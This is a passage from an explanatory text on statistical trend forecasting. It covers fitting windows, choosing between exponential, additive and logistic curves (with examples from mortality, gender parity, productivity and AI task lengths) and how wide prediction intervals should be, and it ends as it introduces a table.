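The average step is a first-to-last estimate, so although the model uses decades of data for every age, the speed of the forecast decline depends on just two values of the index, and changing the start year replaces one of them. (It also changes the estimates of a(x) and b(x).)

Forecasts of life expectancy are less sensitive to the choice of years than forecasts of death rates. At adult ages, the death rate rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If death rates fall by 1 percent a year, then after ten years a 71-year-old faces roughly the risk that a 70-year-old faced at the start, and life expectancy has risen by about a year. With a fall of 1.5 percent a year, the gain is about a year and a half. If two windows give rates of decline half a percentage point apart, their forecasts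 of life expectancy therefore differ by about two and a half years after fifty years. The death rates differ by 28 percent by then, but life expectancy is roughly linear in their logarithm, so its gap grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast.

Lee and Carter tested windows of different lengths on American mortality data. Shortening the window from 90 years to 30 made little difference to their forecast, but windows of 10 or 20 years gave unstable results. This is good evidence that a thirty-year window can be long enough, at least for a series that falls as steadily as American mortality did.

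In 2001 Lee and Timothy Miller tested the model by forecasting as if from earlier years and comparing the results with what happened up to 1998. The model tended to underestimate gains in life expectancy, though by less than the US Social Security Administration's forecasts did. One problem was that b(x), which sets how fast death rates at each age fall relative to other ages, is fixed. Early in the twentieth century, death rates fell fastest among children, and later the decline at older ages sped up. A model fitted from 1900 averages the two periods and so forecasts too slow a decline at older ages, which matters most for the future, since few children now die. Lee and Miller proposed fitting from 1950 instead. The longer window made the forecasts worse because the pattern of decline across ages had changed, even though the index kept falling steadily.

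In Australia the index did not fall in a straight line either. Heather Booth, John Maindonald and Len Smith (2002) tried successive start years and compared how well a straight line fitted the index from each. They chose a start in the late 1960s and also adjusted the index to match the age distribution of deaths. Together, these changes raised the life expectancy forecast above both the original method's and the official one, and halved the forecast error. It is hard to say how much of that came from the choice of start year alone. Almost any series looks straight over a short enough stretch, so a good fit from a start year chosen for straightness is weak evidence that the line will continue.

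Later work often uses whatever period the records cover. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, forecast deaths by age in 24 countries using a method related to Lee and Carter's. Their data start when each country's records begin, in 1751 for Sweden and 1950 for Hungary. They reduce the effect of the different start dates with exponential smoothing, which gives more weight to recent years, so Swedish deaths in the 1750s should have little influence on the forecast.

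The end of the window has also become a problem. In *Interpretable models for forecasting high-dimensional functional time series*, Shang and Jiménez-Varón (2026) fitted Japanese death rates from 1975 to 2023 and warned that the pandemic years from 2020 may be a structural shock that makes forecasts less accurate. In the Lee-Carter model, a window ending in a pandemic year makes the whole past decline look slower. Lee and Carter allowed separately for a similar shock, the influenza epidemic of 1918, but it lay in the middle of their data, and they knew that death rates had come back down.

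World population forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Extending the fitting window from 2000–2020 to 2000–2023 lowers the fitted growth rate from 1.23 to 1.18 percent and the forecast for 2100 from 21.0 to 20.0 billion. Annual growth fell to 0.80 percent in 2021 and had recovered only to 0.87 percent by 2023, so the forecaster has to decide how much of that slowdown will last.

### The moving date of gender parity

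The World Economic Forum estimates each year how long the world will take to reach equality between women and men. Its Global Gender Gap Index covers economic opportunity, education, health and politics. For each indicator, the Forum divides the women's figure by the men's, as the World Economic Forum's *Benchmarking gender gaps, 2025* (2025) explains, and it combines the ratios into a score on which 100 percent means parity. It then extends the trend since 2006, when the index began. This trend adds the same number of points every year instead of the same percentage, but its slope also depends on which years are fitted.

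The latest estimate of the time left to reach gender parity is 120 years. Deccan Chronicle's *Gender Parity Still 120 Years Away* (2026) reports that parity in the 97 economies covered since 2006 rose from 64.2 percent that year to 69.4 percent in 2026. At that pace, 0.26 points a year, the remaining 30.6 points would take about 118 years, close to the Forum's 120.

Each annual report adds a year of data to the window.

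| Report | Years to parity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 99.5 | 2120 |
| 2021 | 135.6 | 2157 |
| 2022 | 132 | 2154 |
| 2023 | 131 | 2154 |
| 2024 | 134 | 2158 |
| 2025 | 123 | 2148 |
| 2026 | 120 | 2146 |

The date moved by 37 years between the 2020 and 2021 reports. The global score had slipped by only 0.6 points, but the whole rise since 2006 had been only about four points, so a small fall took away a good part of the measured pace. If S is the latest score, S0 the score in 2006 and n the number of years between them, the time to parity is

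n(100 − S)/(S − S0)

and a small rise in the total, S − S0, makes the result very sensitive. With the 2026 figures, a change of a tenth of a point in the latest score moves the date by nearly three years. The set of countries also changes slightly from report to report. The World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2024* (2024) used 101, and the World Economic Forum's *Global Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025) used 100.

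A shorter window would be much worse. The 2024 report found that the score had risen by 0.1 points in a year, and the 2025 report found a rise of 0.4. A forecaster who extended only the latest year's change would have estimated 314 years to parity in 2024 and 78 in 2025, while the Forum's estimates were 134 and 123. The Forum starts in 2006 because the index began then. This keeps the estimate fairly steady, but the year has no special significance for the position of women. Readers can reasonably conclude that parity is more than a lifetime away if the pace since 2006 continues, but changes in the estimate from one year to the next mean very little.

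### Ways of choosing a window

The easiest safeguard is a grid like the one for world population, with every plausible start and end year. It takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet and makes it difficult for a forecaster to pick a flattering window without anyone noticing. Stephanie Seneff's autism forecast would have looked much less certain beside forecasts from later start years. But the grid does not show which cell is most reliable, and neighbouring windows share most of their data, so twenty cells may agree only because they all include the same unusual decade.

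A forecaster who cannot choose between the windows can average the forecasts from all of them. The average is never further from the truth than the individual forecasts are on average, so it protects against picking the worst window. Averaging also gives more weight to recent years, because they appear in more of the windows. Averaging the growth rates from the seven windows ending in 2020 gives the 2010s a weight of 37 percent and the 1950s a weight of 2 percent. Averaging works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low. All seven forecasts of world population in 2100 are far above the UN median, and they average about 25 billion.

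Forecasters use tests for structural breaks to look for the date when the growth rate changed. In the classic version, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, the forecaster names a date, fits one line to the whole series and separate lines to the two parts, and checks whether the separate lines reduce the squared errors by more than chance would. A forecaster who searches for the date needs a higher threshold, because the largest of many differences will often be large by chance. For a single growth rate, the change must be about three standard errors instead of two, according to critical values that Donald Andrews calculated in 1993.

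The tests are weakest for recent changes, which matter most to a forecaster, so finding no break is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A search for an unknown date normally skips the first and last 15 percent of the series, so in seventy years of data it cannot find a break in the last ten. Detection is slow even when the date is known. If the church's growth rate, with its standard deviation of 1.5 points, fell permanently by one point after forty years, the forecaster would need about 32 more years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. By then, membership would be 27 percent below the old trend.

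A test can also find a break where there was only a gradual slowdown. World population growth averaged 1.81 percent a year in the 1980s and 1.47 percent in the 1990s, the largest drop between decades, so a test might well place a break around 1990. An exponential curve fitted only to the years since 1990 would reach 22 billion people in 2100. But the growth rate kept falling after 1990, so the average rate for 1990 to 2020 was already too high by 2020.

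The forecaster can also choose the length of the window by running an out-of-sample test for each length and keeping the one with the smallest errors. The table shows this test for world population, with forecasts made twenty years ahead from four dates.

| Forecast | Last 10 years | Last 20 years | All years since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1970 for 1990 | 4% too high | 3% too high | 3% too high |
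| Made in 1980 for 2000 | 4% too high | 6% too high | 6% too high |
| Made in 1990 for 2010 | 9% too high | 9% too high | 11% too high |
| Made in 2000 for 2020 | 5% too high | 9% too high | 12% too high |
| Average error | 5.6% | 6.8% | 8.0% |

The ten-year window gives the most accurate forecasts, which makes sense for a series with little noise and a falling growth rate. In a noisier series, such as converts to a small church, it might well do worse. But four overlapping tests are not many, and the more windows the forecaster tries, the more likely it is that the best one did well by luck. Long horizons are the hardest to test. Shang and Haberman held back the last twenty years of each country's data, which gave them twenty forecasts one year ahead but only one forecast twenty years ahead. A series that starts in 1950 is too short to test a forecast eighty years ahead.

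With the latest data, the winning window would be 2010 to 2020, which gives a forecast of 20 billion for 2100. The test ranks the windows correctly, but every forecast in the table is too high because growth slowed after each one. As long as growth keeps slowing, a curve with a constant growth rate will overshoot, whichever years the forecaster fits.

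## Deciding whether growth is exponential, linear or S-shaped

When a series' percentage growth rate is falling, as it is for world population, the forecaster needs a curve whose percentage growth rate also falls. The usual choices are a straight line and the S-shaped logistic curve. These two and the exponential curve can look alike over the years the data cover but give very different long-run forecasts.

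### The three curves

Additive growth adds the same amount every year:

y = a + bt

where a is the starting size, b is the yearly increase and t is the number of years. The percentage growth rate is b/y, so it halves each time the series doubles. Exponential growth, y = a·exp(rt), keeps the growth rate at r.

Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling:

y = L/(1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

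Here L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the very start, and m is the midpoint, the year in which the series reaches half its ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, start from the rule behind the curve, which is that the series increases at the yearly rate

r·y·(1 − y/L)

The r·y is ordinary exponential growth. The bracket is a damping term, close to 1 while the series is small and 0 at the ceiling. The growth rate is therefore r(1 − y/L). At a tenth of its ceiling, a logistic series has lost only a tenth of its initial growth rate, and at half the ceiling it has lost half. (In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the rate rises with the level.)

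Just as an exponential series is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a logistic series is a straight line on a chart of its percentage growth rate against its level. The line slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The choice of curve matters even for a series as smooth as world population. A straight line fitted to the United Nations figures for 1950, 1960 and 1970 adds 60 million people a year and reaches 6.7 billion in 2020, which is 15 percent too low. The exponential fit to the same figures was 25 percent too high.

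### Why a ceiling does not show in early data

Suppose a series grows from 1 to 10 in 80 years, or about 2.9 percent a year. An exponential curve passes through both values, but so does a logistic curve with any ceiling above 10. The table compares four such logistic curves with the exponential curve.

| Ceiling | Largest gap from the exponential curve in the first 80 years | Value after 80 more years |
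|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 19 |
| 50 | 5.6% | 38 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 92 |
| None (exponential) | 0 | 100 |

With a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve stays within 2.6 percent of the exponential one over the observed years, and a line fitted between the two could halve that gap. Few counts of church members or historical populations are that accurate. Yet the exponential forecast for year 160 is nearly twice the logistic one. Only the series with a ceiling of 20, which reaches its midpoint in year 80, has bent enough for a forecaster to notice in ordinary data.

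More accurate data would help only if the series really were logistic. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the damping term could, for example, stay at exactly 1 until the series reaches half its ceiling and then start to fall. Growth would be purely exponential up to that point, so even perfect data from those years could not reveal the ceiling. Their practical example is a new technology bought first by enthusiasts, whose purchases may give no information about how many other people will ever want it. The same could be true of a church that first recruits the people most open to its message.

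### How uncertain an estimated ceiling is

Rearranging the formula for the logistic growth rate gives the ceiling as

L = y/(1 − g/r)

where g is the present growth rate and r the initial one. Take a series that started at 3 percent a year, has reached a level of 10 and is now growing at 2.7 percent. The ceiling is 100. If the forecaster measures the present rate as 2.8 percent, the ceiling comes out at 150, and if they measure 2.6 percent, it comes out at 75. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is easy to make. When the same series has reached 50 and is growing at 1.5 percent, an error of the same size moves the estimate only between 94 and 107.

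The best-known attempt to measure this uncertainty is a simulation by Debecker and Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, which fitted some 35,000 S-curves to artificial data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one with 90 percent confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) restates the result with 95 percent confidence.

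The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) describes a smaller simulation whose results look much worse. It fits curves to 16 noisy points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. When the points ran up to the midpoint, the software could not find a solution. When they ran to 88 percent of the ceiling, estimates of the ceiling ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 in repeated trials, and at 95 percent they still ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

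The two simulations differ mainly in their errors. The blog post's errors were about 5 percent of the ceiling at every point, which is several times the earliest values. Errors in social series usually grow with the series, so Debecker and Modis's simulation is probably closer to what a forecaster of church membership or population would face. But both simulations used data generated from a logistic curve, and a forecaster cannot assume that real data follow one.

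Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. Modis, who had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits to real series, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, which puts the midpoint at about the present. They suggest treating an estimate made before the midpoint as a lower bound. Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

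Forecasts of epidemics and oil production have predicted an end to growth too early. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise.

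World population shows how much the estimate can move. Three values equally spaced in time determine a logistic curve. If x0, x1 and x2 are their reciprocals (1/y), the ceiling is

L = (x0 + x2 − 2x1)/(x0·x2 − x1²)

The table applies this to the last three ten-yearly figures available at each date, using the UN's 2024 revision.

| Estimate made in | Growth rate in the previous two decades | Estimated ceiling |
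|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.90%, then 2.03% | None |
| 1980 | 2.03%, then 1.85% | 11.6 billion |
| 1990 | 1.85%, then 1.81% | 35 billion |
| 2000 | 1.81%, then 1.47% | 9.6 billion |
| 2010 | 1.47%, then 1.29% | 12.7 billion |
| 2020 | 1.29%, then 1.16% | 15.2 billion |

In 1970 the percentage growth rate had just risen, which cannot happen on a logistic curve. The 1990 estimate is so high because growth had barely slowed in the 1980s. Data from a longer period give steadier results. Fitting the curve to the figures for 1960, 1990 and 2020 gives a ceiling of 12.2 billion, still well above the UN's projected peak.

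Forecasters do better when they set the ceiling of an S-shaped curve using information from outside the series. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population. But this gives only an upper limit, and the series may level off far below it.

### The dispute over productivity

Economists have argued most carefully about exponential and additive growth in the case of total factor productivity, or TFP. The standard definition starts from the formula

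Y = A·K^α·H^(1−α)

where Y is a country's output, K its capital, H the hours its people work, and α the weight of capital, about 0.3. TFP is A, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour do not account for. It rises when people get more out of the same machines and hours, through better technology, better organisation or, in most versions, better education. Since the 1950s, textbook models have assumed that A grows exponentially.

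Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that US productivity grows by a constant amount each year. If productivity in 1947 is 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since then. That was growth of nearly 2.5 percent a year at first, but only half that by the time productivity had doubled, about 40 years later. On Philippon's account, constant increments explain the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists.

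He first tested the models by fitting both to US data for 1947 to 1983 and forecasting 1984 to 2019. They fitted the early years about equally well, but the additive forecast stayed close to actual productivity and the exponential one ran far above it. Adding 0.0245 a year takes productivity to 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019. An exponential curve through the same values for 1947 and 1983 reaches 3.54 in 2019, 28 percent higher.

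A result from one split of one country's data could be due to chance, so Philippon also made forecasts ten years ahead from every year in 23 countries, with data from 1890 to 2019. He re-estimated the trend each year, giving recent years more weight. The exponential model's typical error was about 30 percent larger than the additive model's over the whole period, and 40 to 60 percent larger in the data since 1950. The additive model did better in every country. This is much stronger evidence than the US test, although the 23 countries are not independent trials because they share the same wars, oil shocks and technologies.

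The additive model is weaker over longer periods because the size of the increments changes. In the US they more than tripled around 1930, which Philippon links to the spread of electricity. In Britain he finds earlier breaks at about 1650 and 1830. He suggests a hybrid in which productivity grows additively but has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance each year of entering a new era, where the increment is proportional to the level productivity has reached. This implies a 14 to 26 percent chance of at least one break over thirty years, and 39 to 63 percent over a century. Under the hybrid, growth would be nearly linear for decades but compound over centuries.

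The deeper disagreement is about whether new ideas add to productivity or multiply it. In Philippon's example, a microscope helps researchers find new molecules, which improve health. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would also have to help people build better microscopes. He also calculates that if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, US productivity would now be 58 percent higher under exponential growth and about 10 percent higher under additive growth. He finds the first figure implausible, but economists who believe that inventions build on each other may not share that intuition.

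Within weeks, the LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios* responded critically by calculating how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. For US productivity since 1954, the ratio was about 50 to 1 in favour of additive growth. Most of this advantage came from how the models treat productivity's yearly ups and downs, which had become smaller in percentage terms. An additive model with shocks of constant size predicts this, since the same shock is a smaller percentage of a larger total, while the plain exponential model assumes that the percentage swings stay the same. When both models allowed the size of the shocks to change over time, the ratio fell to 1.56. Someone who had thought the two models equally likely would then give the additive one a probability of 61 percent.

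The post also compared the models on the long British series, giving both of them breaks at Philippon's dates. The exponential model did better by a factor of 3,742. The author did not believe that number and warned that it more likely came from a coding mistake or a failed search for the best fit. The British series is also a rough proxy, which Philippon built from income per person because nobody has good figures for hours and capital that far back. The comparison is weak evidence for exponential growth, but it does count against the claim that growth was additive between the breaks.

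A comment under another forum post, *Is growth linear not exponential*, made the simpler point that a straight line and an exponential curve can be too close to tell apart in recent data. One official US series has grown by 0.7 percent a year since 1955, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percent. Over 65 years at that rate, a line and an exponential with the same endpoints are at most 2.6 percent apart. If shocks to the series are permanent, they would typically push it about 4.4 percent off its path by the middle of the period, which is more than the gap between the curves. Philippon's series, however, grew by 1.45 percent a year, which puts the two curves 14 percent apart in the middle, about twice the typical effect of the shocks.

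Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the models again using Bayesian methods, which start from a stated belief and revise it as data arrive. They started with a 90 percent chance that the exponential model was right. For each year, they calculated the probability each model assigned to the level US productivity actually reached ten years later, then shifted the odds towards the model with the higher probability. They gave this evidence a quarter of its usual weight because the standard method tends to shift the odds too far when data are noisy.

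The data up to 1960 settled nothing, partly because the break around 1930 made growth look as if it were speeding up. From the 1970s the odds moved to the additive model, and by 2022 its probability was close to 1. Its ten-year forecasts had an average squared error of 0.068, against 0.158 for the exponential model. It also did better in 22 of 23 countries since 1950. (The text names Ireland as the exception, but the table of errors gives Greece, so one of them is probably a slip.)

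Two results largely answer the objection about the error model. When Jones and colleagues let the size of the shocks take four different values over the period in both models, the additive model still finished with a probability near 1. The comparison of squared errors also doesn't depend on any assumption about the shocks. However, the probabilities are probably too extreme. Ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years overlap by nine years, so a single good decade is counted many times, and I doubt that the discount fully corrects for this.

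The objection about longer data still stands, because the paper's data start in 1890 and it does not retest the earlier British series. The claim has also become narrower. The February 2026 draft found additive growth "across countries and time periods". In the July 2026 version, Jones and colleagues describe US growth as "conditionally additive", meaning that the expected size of the next increase does not depend on the level already reached. They say that the international series are consistent with this.

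The additive model has a better record than the exponential model at forecasting productivity a few decades ahead. Philippon estimated that US output, with a constant population, would double between 2020 and 2060 under the exponential model but grow by 59 percent under the additive one.

### The length of tasks that AI systems can do

A forecaster can hardly test rival curves with a very short series. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task a system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a log-linear trend to 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that this length doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent range of 166 to 240 days. With 2024 models alone, it doubled every 143 days.

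The strongest model in Kwa and colleagues' data, OpenAI's o3, managed tasks of about 110 minutes. Projecting 600 days ahead gives 14 hours at the slower rate and 34 hours at the faster one. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend, which rested on seven models. They thought most of the uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and from differences between test tasks and real work, and the 95 percent range includes neither.

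### Choosing between the curves

Forecasters should first ask what could stop the growth. Modis recommends a logistic curve only where something multiplies and competes for a limited resource, such as a new product in a market of known size. If there is no such limit, or nobody can roughly estimate it, forecasters should put little trust in the curve's fitted ceiling.

Next, the forecaster tests all three curves out of sample. If one model includes a structural break or shocks of changing size, the others should too. Otherwise, that model may forecast better because of the added feature rather than the shape of its curve.

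The table gives thirty-year forecasts of world population. Each forecast uses the previous twenty years of data and starts from the last value.

| Forecast | Exponential | Additive | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 1970 for 2000 | 8% too high | 11% too low | 8% too high (no ceiling found) |
| Made in 1980 for 2010 | 13% too high | 6% too low | 2% too low |
| Made in 1990 for 2020 | 17% too high | 1% too low | 12% too high |
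| Average error | 13% | 6% | 7% |

The additive curve did best on average because the world has added between 75 and 88 million people a year in every decade since 1970. But in 1970 it was the worst of the three, and a forecaster at the time had no earlier test that could have shown this. The average errors of the additive and logistic curves, 6 and 7 percent, are too close to choose between them on the basis of three overlapping forecasts. The exponential curve was too high every time, by a growing margin, which is a good reason to drop it as the main forecast.

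When more than one curve fits the data, the forecaster should publish all the curves that fit and say when their forecasts diverge. Fitted to world population from 2000 to 2020, the exponential, additive and logistic curves give 8.9, 8.7 and 8.7 billion people in 2030, so the choice hardly matters for that date. They give 11.4, 10.5 and 10.4 billion in 2050, and 21.0, 14.7 and 13.2 billion in 2100. All three are above the UN's median projection for 2100, which has the population shrinking by then. None of these curves can turn downwards, so testing them against each other could not have produced that forecast.

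## Working out how wide the range of outcomes should be

The exponential, additive and logistic curves forecast a world population of between 13.2 and 21.0 billion in 2100, and the actual figure could fall outside that range. Forecasters express uncertainty with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. Software calculates these intervals automatically, but they are usually much too narrow for trend forecasts several decades ahead.

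### Three sources of error

Suppose a forecaster extends fifty years of income growth by another fifty. Wars, recessions and inventions will push income off its path, even if the forecaster knows the underlying growth rate exactly. In practice the forecaster has to estimate that rate from fifty years that had their own shocks, and any error in the estimate compounds. The model may also be wrong, because income may not keep growing exponentially even if it has so far.

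In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman writes that the usual intervals are too narrow because they account only for random shocks. When he and his colleagues tested 95 percent intervals from one family of forecasting methods on data they had held back, the intervals contained only 71 to 87 percent of the actual values. Chatfield (1998) gives a related reason in *Prediction Intervals*, which is that forecasts of new data usually miss by more than the fit to the old data suggests.

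### What a regression leaves out

If a church's membership falls 10 percent below its trend line this year, a log-linear fit puts it back on the line next year, as if the lost members had returned. A random walk with drift treats the loss as permanent, so every later forecast is also 10 percent lower.

The two assumptions give very different ranges. If a series is really a random walk with yearly shocks of 3.5 percent, a line fitted to fifty years of its growth will typically have a scatter of about 6.6 percent around it. The 95 percent interval for fifty years ahead will then run from about 15 percent below the forecast to 18 percent above it. But the true standard deviation of the forecast error is about 39 percent, so the interval would contain the outcome only about three times in ten.

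The regression interval allows for only one year's scatter at the end of the forecast, although fifty years of shocks will have accumulated by then. It also relies on the reported standard error of the slope, which is too small when errors carry over from year to year. Many plotting programs shade an even narrower band, about 10 percent either way in this example, which covers only uncertainty about the line's position, not the scatter around it.

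### The range for a random walk with drift

The correct range for a random walk with drift takes a few lines to derive. Let y be the logarithm of the series today, r the true average growth rate and u the shock in each year, with standard deviation σ. After h years the logarithm will be

y + rh + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_h)

The forecaster predicts y + Rh, where R is the average growth rate over the last T years. The error is the difference between the two:

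h(r − R) + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_h)

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of h future shocks has variance hσ². The average R contains T past shocks, so its variance is σ²/T. The forecast multiplies the error in R by h, which multiplies the variance by h² and gives h²σ²/T. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the total variance is

σ²(h + h²/T)

With σ = 3.5 percent and T = h = 50, the variance is 0.035² × (50 + 50) = 0.1225, so the standard deviation is 0.35. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 0.686 on the logarithmic scale. Since exp(−0.686) is 0.50 and exp(0.686) is 1.99, the range runs from about half to about twice the central forecast.

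The table gives the 95 percent range for other horizons and windows, as multiples of the central forecast, with σ still 3.5 percent.

| Years ahead | 20 years of data | 50 years of data | 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 to 1.30 | 0.79 to 1.27 | 0.80 to 1.26 |
| 25 | 0.60 to 1.67 | 0.66 to 1.52 | 0.68 to 1.47 |
| 50 | 0.40 to 2.48 | 0.50 to 1.99 | 0.55 to 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.19 to 5.37 | 0.30 to 3.28 | 0.38 to 2.64 |

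The variance from future shocks grows in proportion to the horizon, and the variance from error in the estimated growth rate grows with the square of the horizon. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the data window. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated growth rate, which is why twenty years of data are of so little use for a forecast a century ahead. More data reduces only the error in the growth rate, so even a forecaster who knew the rate exactly would have a range of 0.62 to 1.62 after fifty years.

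The forecaster estimates σ as the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm. A steadier series gives a narrower range. The church in the earlier example, whose yearly growth had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would have a fifty-year range of 0.75 to 1.34.

### A test on technology costs

The formula's accuracy depends on its assumption of independent shocks around a constant growth rate. The broadest direct test comes from technology. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From every possible past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the five yearly changes before that date. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

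The cost of milk fell by about 2 percent a year and varied little, while the cost of transistors fell by about 39 percent a year with large swings. To compare forecast errors across such different products, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the product's own recent volatility. This let them average the squared errors over all the products and plot the result against the forecast horizon.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, in proportion to h + h²/T, but they were about twice the predicted size throughout. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by shocks that carry over, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. A model with one setting for the strength of this carry-over matched the errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years. However, they chose that setting to match the errors. The carry-over they measured directly in the individual series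 was much weaker, and a model with that value did not fit. Some of the extra error may therefore come from changes in the growth rate. Whatever the cause, the range should be about 40 percent wider on the logarithmic scale, which in the fifty-year example means 0.39 to 2.6 times the central forecast.

They also tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The errors fell as the window grew, roughly as they should if the growth rate is constant. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test a window longer than 16. In the earlier test on world population, where growth kept slowing, the shortest window did best.

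When a trend is strong, its direction can be fairly predictable even if the range of outcomes is wide. Solar panel prices fell by about 10 percent a year, with yearly shocks of 15 percent, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. But most social series grow by 1 or 2 percent a year, so the range soon becomes wide compared with the expected growth.

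Technology costs also differ from social series because they can halve again and again without reaching a limit, while the number of church members or people cannot keep doubling. Farmer and Lafond thought that production volumes, which are totals like population, were more likely than costs to depart from exponential growth. They also chose products whose costs had fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known, so the test probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. The main test included no forecasts beyond 20 years. The results support the shape of the formula, but they are weak evidence about a church's membership or a country's population fifty years ahead.

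### Ranges for US income over 10 to 75 years

*Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) presents a method that gives a range for average growth over the next 10 to 75 years without assuming that shocks are independent. Yearly ups and downs mostly cancel out over such periods, so the slow swings matter most, and even a long record contains only a few of them. Müller and Watson reduced quarterly data on US income per person from 1947 to 2014 to the average growth rate and 12 other numbers, each measuring how closely growth followed a smooth wave of a particular length, from about 11 to 136 years. They discarded the faster movements because these can mislead a forecaster about the slow ones.

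The range depends on how long a change in growth lasts. Slow growth may be followed by a catch-up, it may have no effect on later growth, or the growth rate may wander with no tendency to return. Müller and Watson calculated a range for each possibility across this spectrum, then combined the ranges, giving more weight to the possibilities that fitted the 12 numbers better. They also calculated a wider range that should contain the outcome with at least the stated probability under every pattern of persistence they considered.

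| Years ahead | 67 percent range | Wider version | 90 percent range | Wider version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 | same | 0.3 to 3.7 | same |
| 25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.8 | −0.6 to 2.9 |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 2.7 | −0.9 to 3.2 |

*Average growth of US income per person, percent a year, from 2014.*

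The standard ranges for average growth narrow as the horizon lengthens because good and bad years cancel out, but the range for income widens because small differences in growth compound. After fifty years, the 67 percent range for income is 2.1 to 3.3 times its starting level. The wider 90 percent version runs from a fall of about a quarter to a more than fourfold increase.

Dividing the random-walk error by h gives average growth a variance of σ²(1/h + 1/T). Yearly income growth after the war had a standard deviation of 2.4 percent, so this simple formula gives a fifty-year 67 percent range 0.87 percentage points wide, close to the 0.9 in the table. Its 90 percent range is 1.5 points wide, narrower than the 2.0 in the table and the 3.5 in the wider version. The more elaborate method mostly adds unlikely outcomes, especially very slow growth.

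The range for average US population growth widens with the horizon because immigration and birth rates shift for decades at a time. Averaging over more years would otherwise narrow it. The 67 percent range is 0.6 to 1.0 percent a year over ten years and 0.4 to 1.3 percent over 75 years.

Müller and Watson tested the method on simulated data in which the growth rate jumped about once a decade. When the jumps were large, the outcome fell within the standard 67 percent range only 58 percent of the time, but it fell within the wider version 67 percent of the time. This is a good reason to prefer the wider version for any series whose growth rate has shifted before.

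A change in volatility is harder to handle. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 using data since 1901, when yearly growth had a standard deviation of 7.8 percent, more than three times the postwar figure. If changes in growth soon fade, the 67 percent range for average growth over the next 46 years is 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. At the low end, income would rise by 5 percent over the whole period, and at the high end it would multiply by five and a half. Actual growth was 2.1 percent. With postwar volatility, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The wider range was probably reasonable so soon after the Depression and the war, though it looks far too wide now.

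### A test on a century of forecasts

The best evidence on whether such ranges hold for economic series comes from Lunsford and West (2024), *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They used 136 yearly series, most running from the 1870s to 2020, on ten variables in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they made 68 percent ranges for its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. If a model's ranges are the right width, about 68 percent of the outcomes should fall inside them.

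Lunsford and West compared six models. The simplest treats each year's growth as an independent draw around a fixed average, which is the random walk with drift that led to σ²(h + h²/T). In a second model, part of any unusual growth carries over to the next year and then fades. In a third, the growth rate itself wanders as a random walk. They call only the third the "random walk model", which can confuse readers used to applying the term to the level of a series. The other three are versions of Müller and Watson's method, one with a stable growth rate, one with a wandering growth rate, and one with the degree of persistence left open.

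The table gives results from the *Online-Only Appendix for An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024) for the two variables closest to what most trend forecasts cover. Each figure is the median across 17 countries and two ways of choosing the fitting window.

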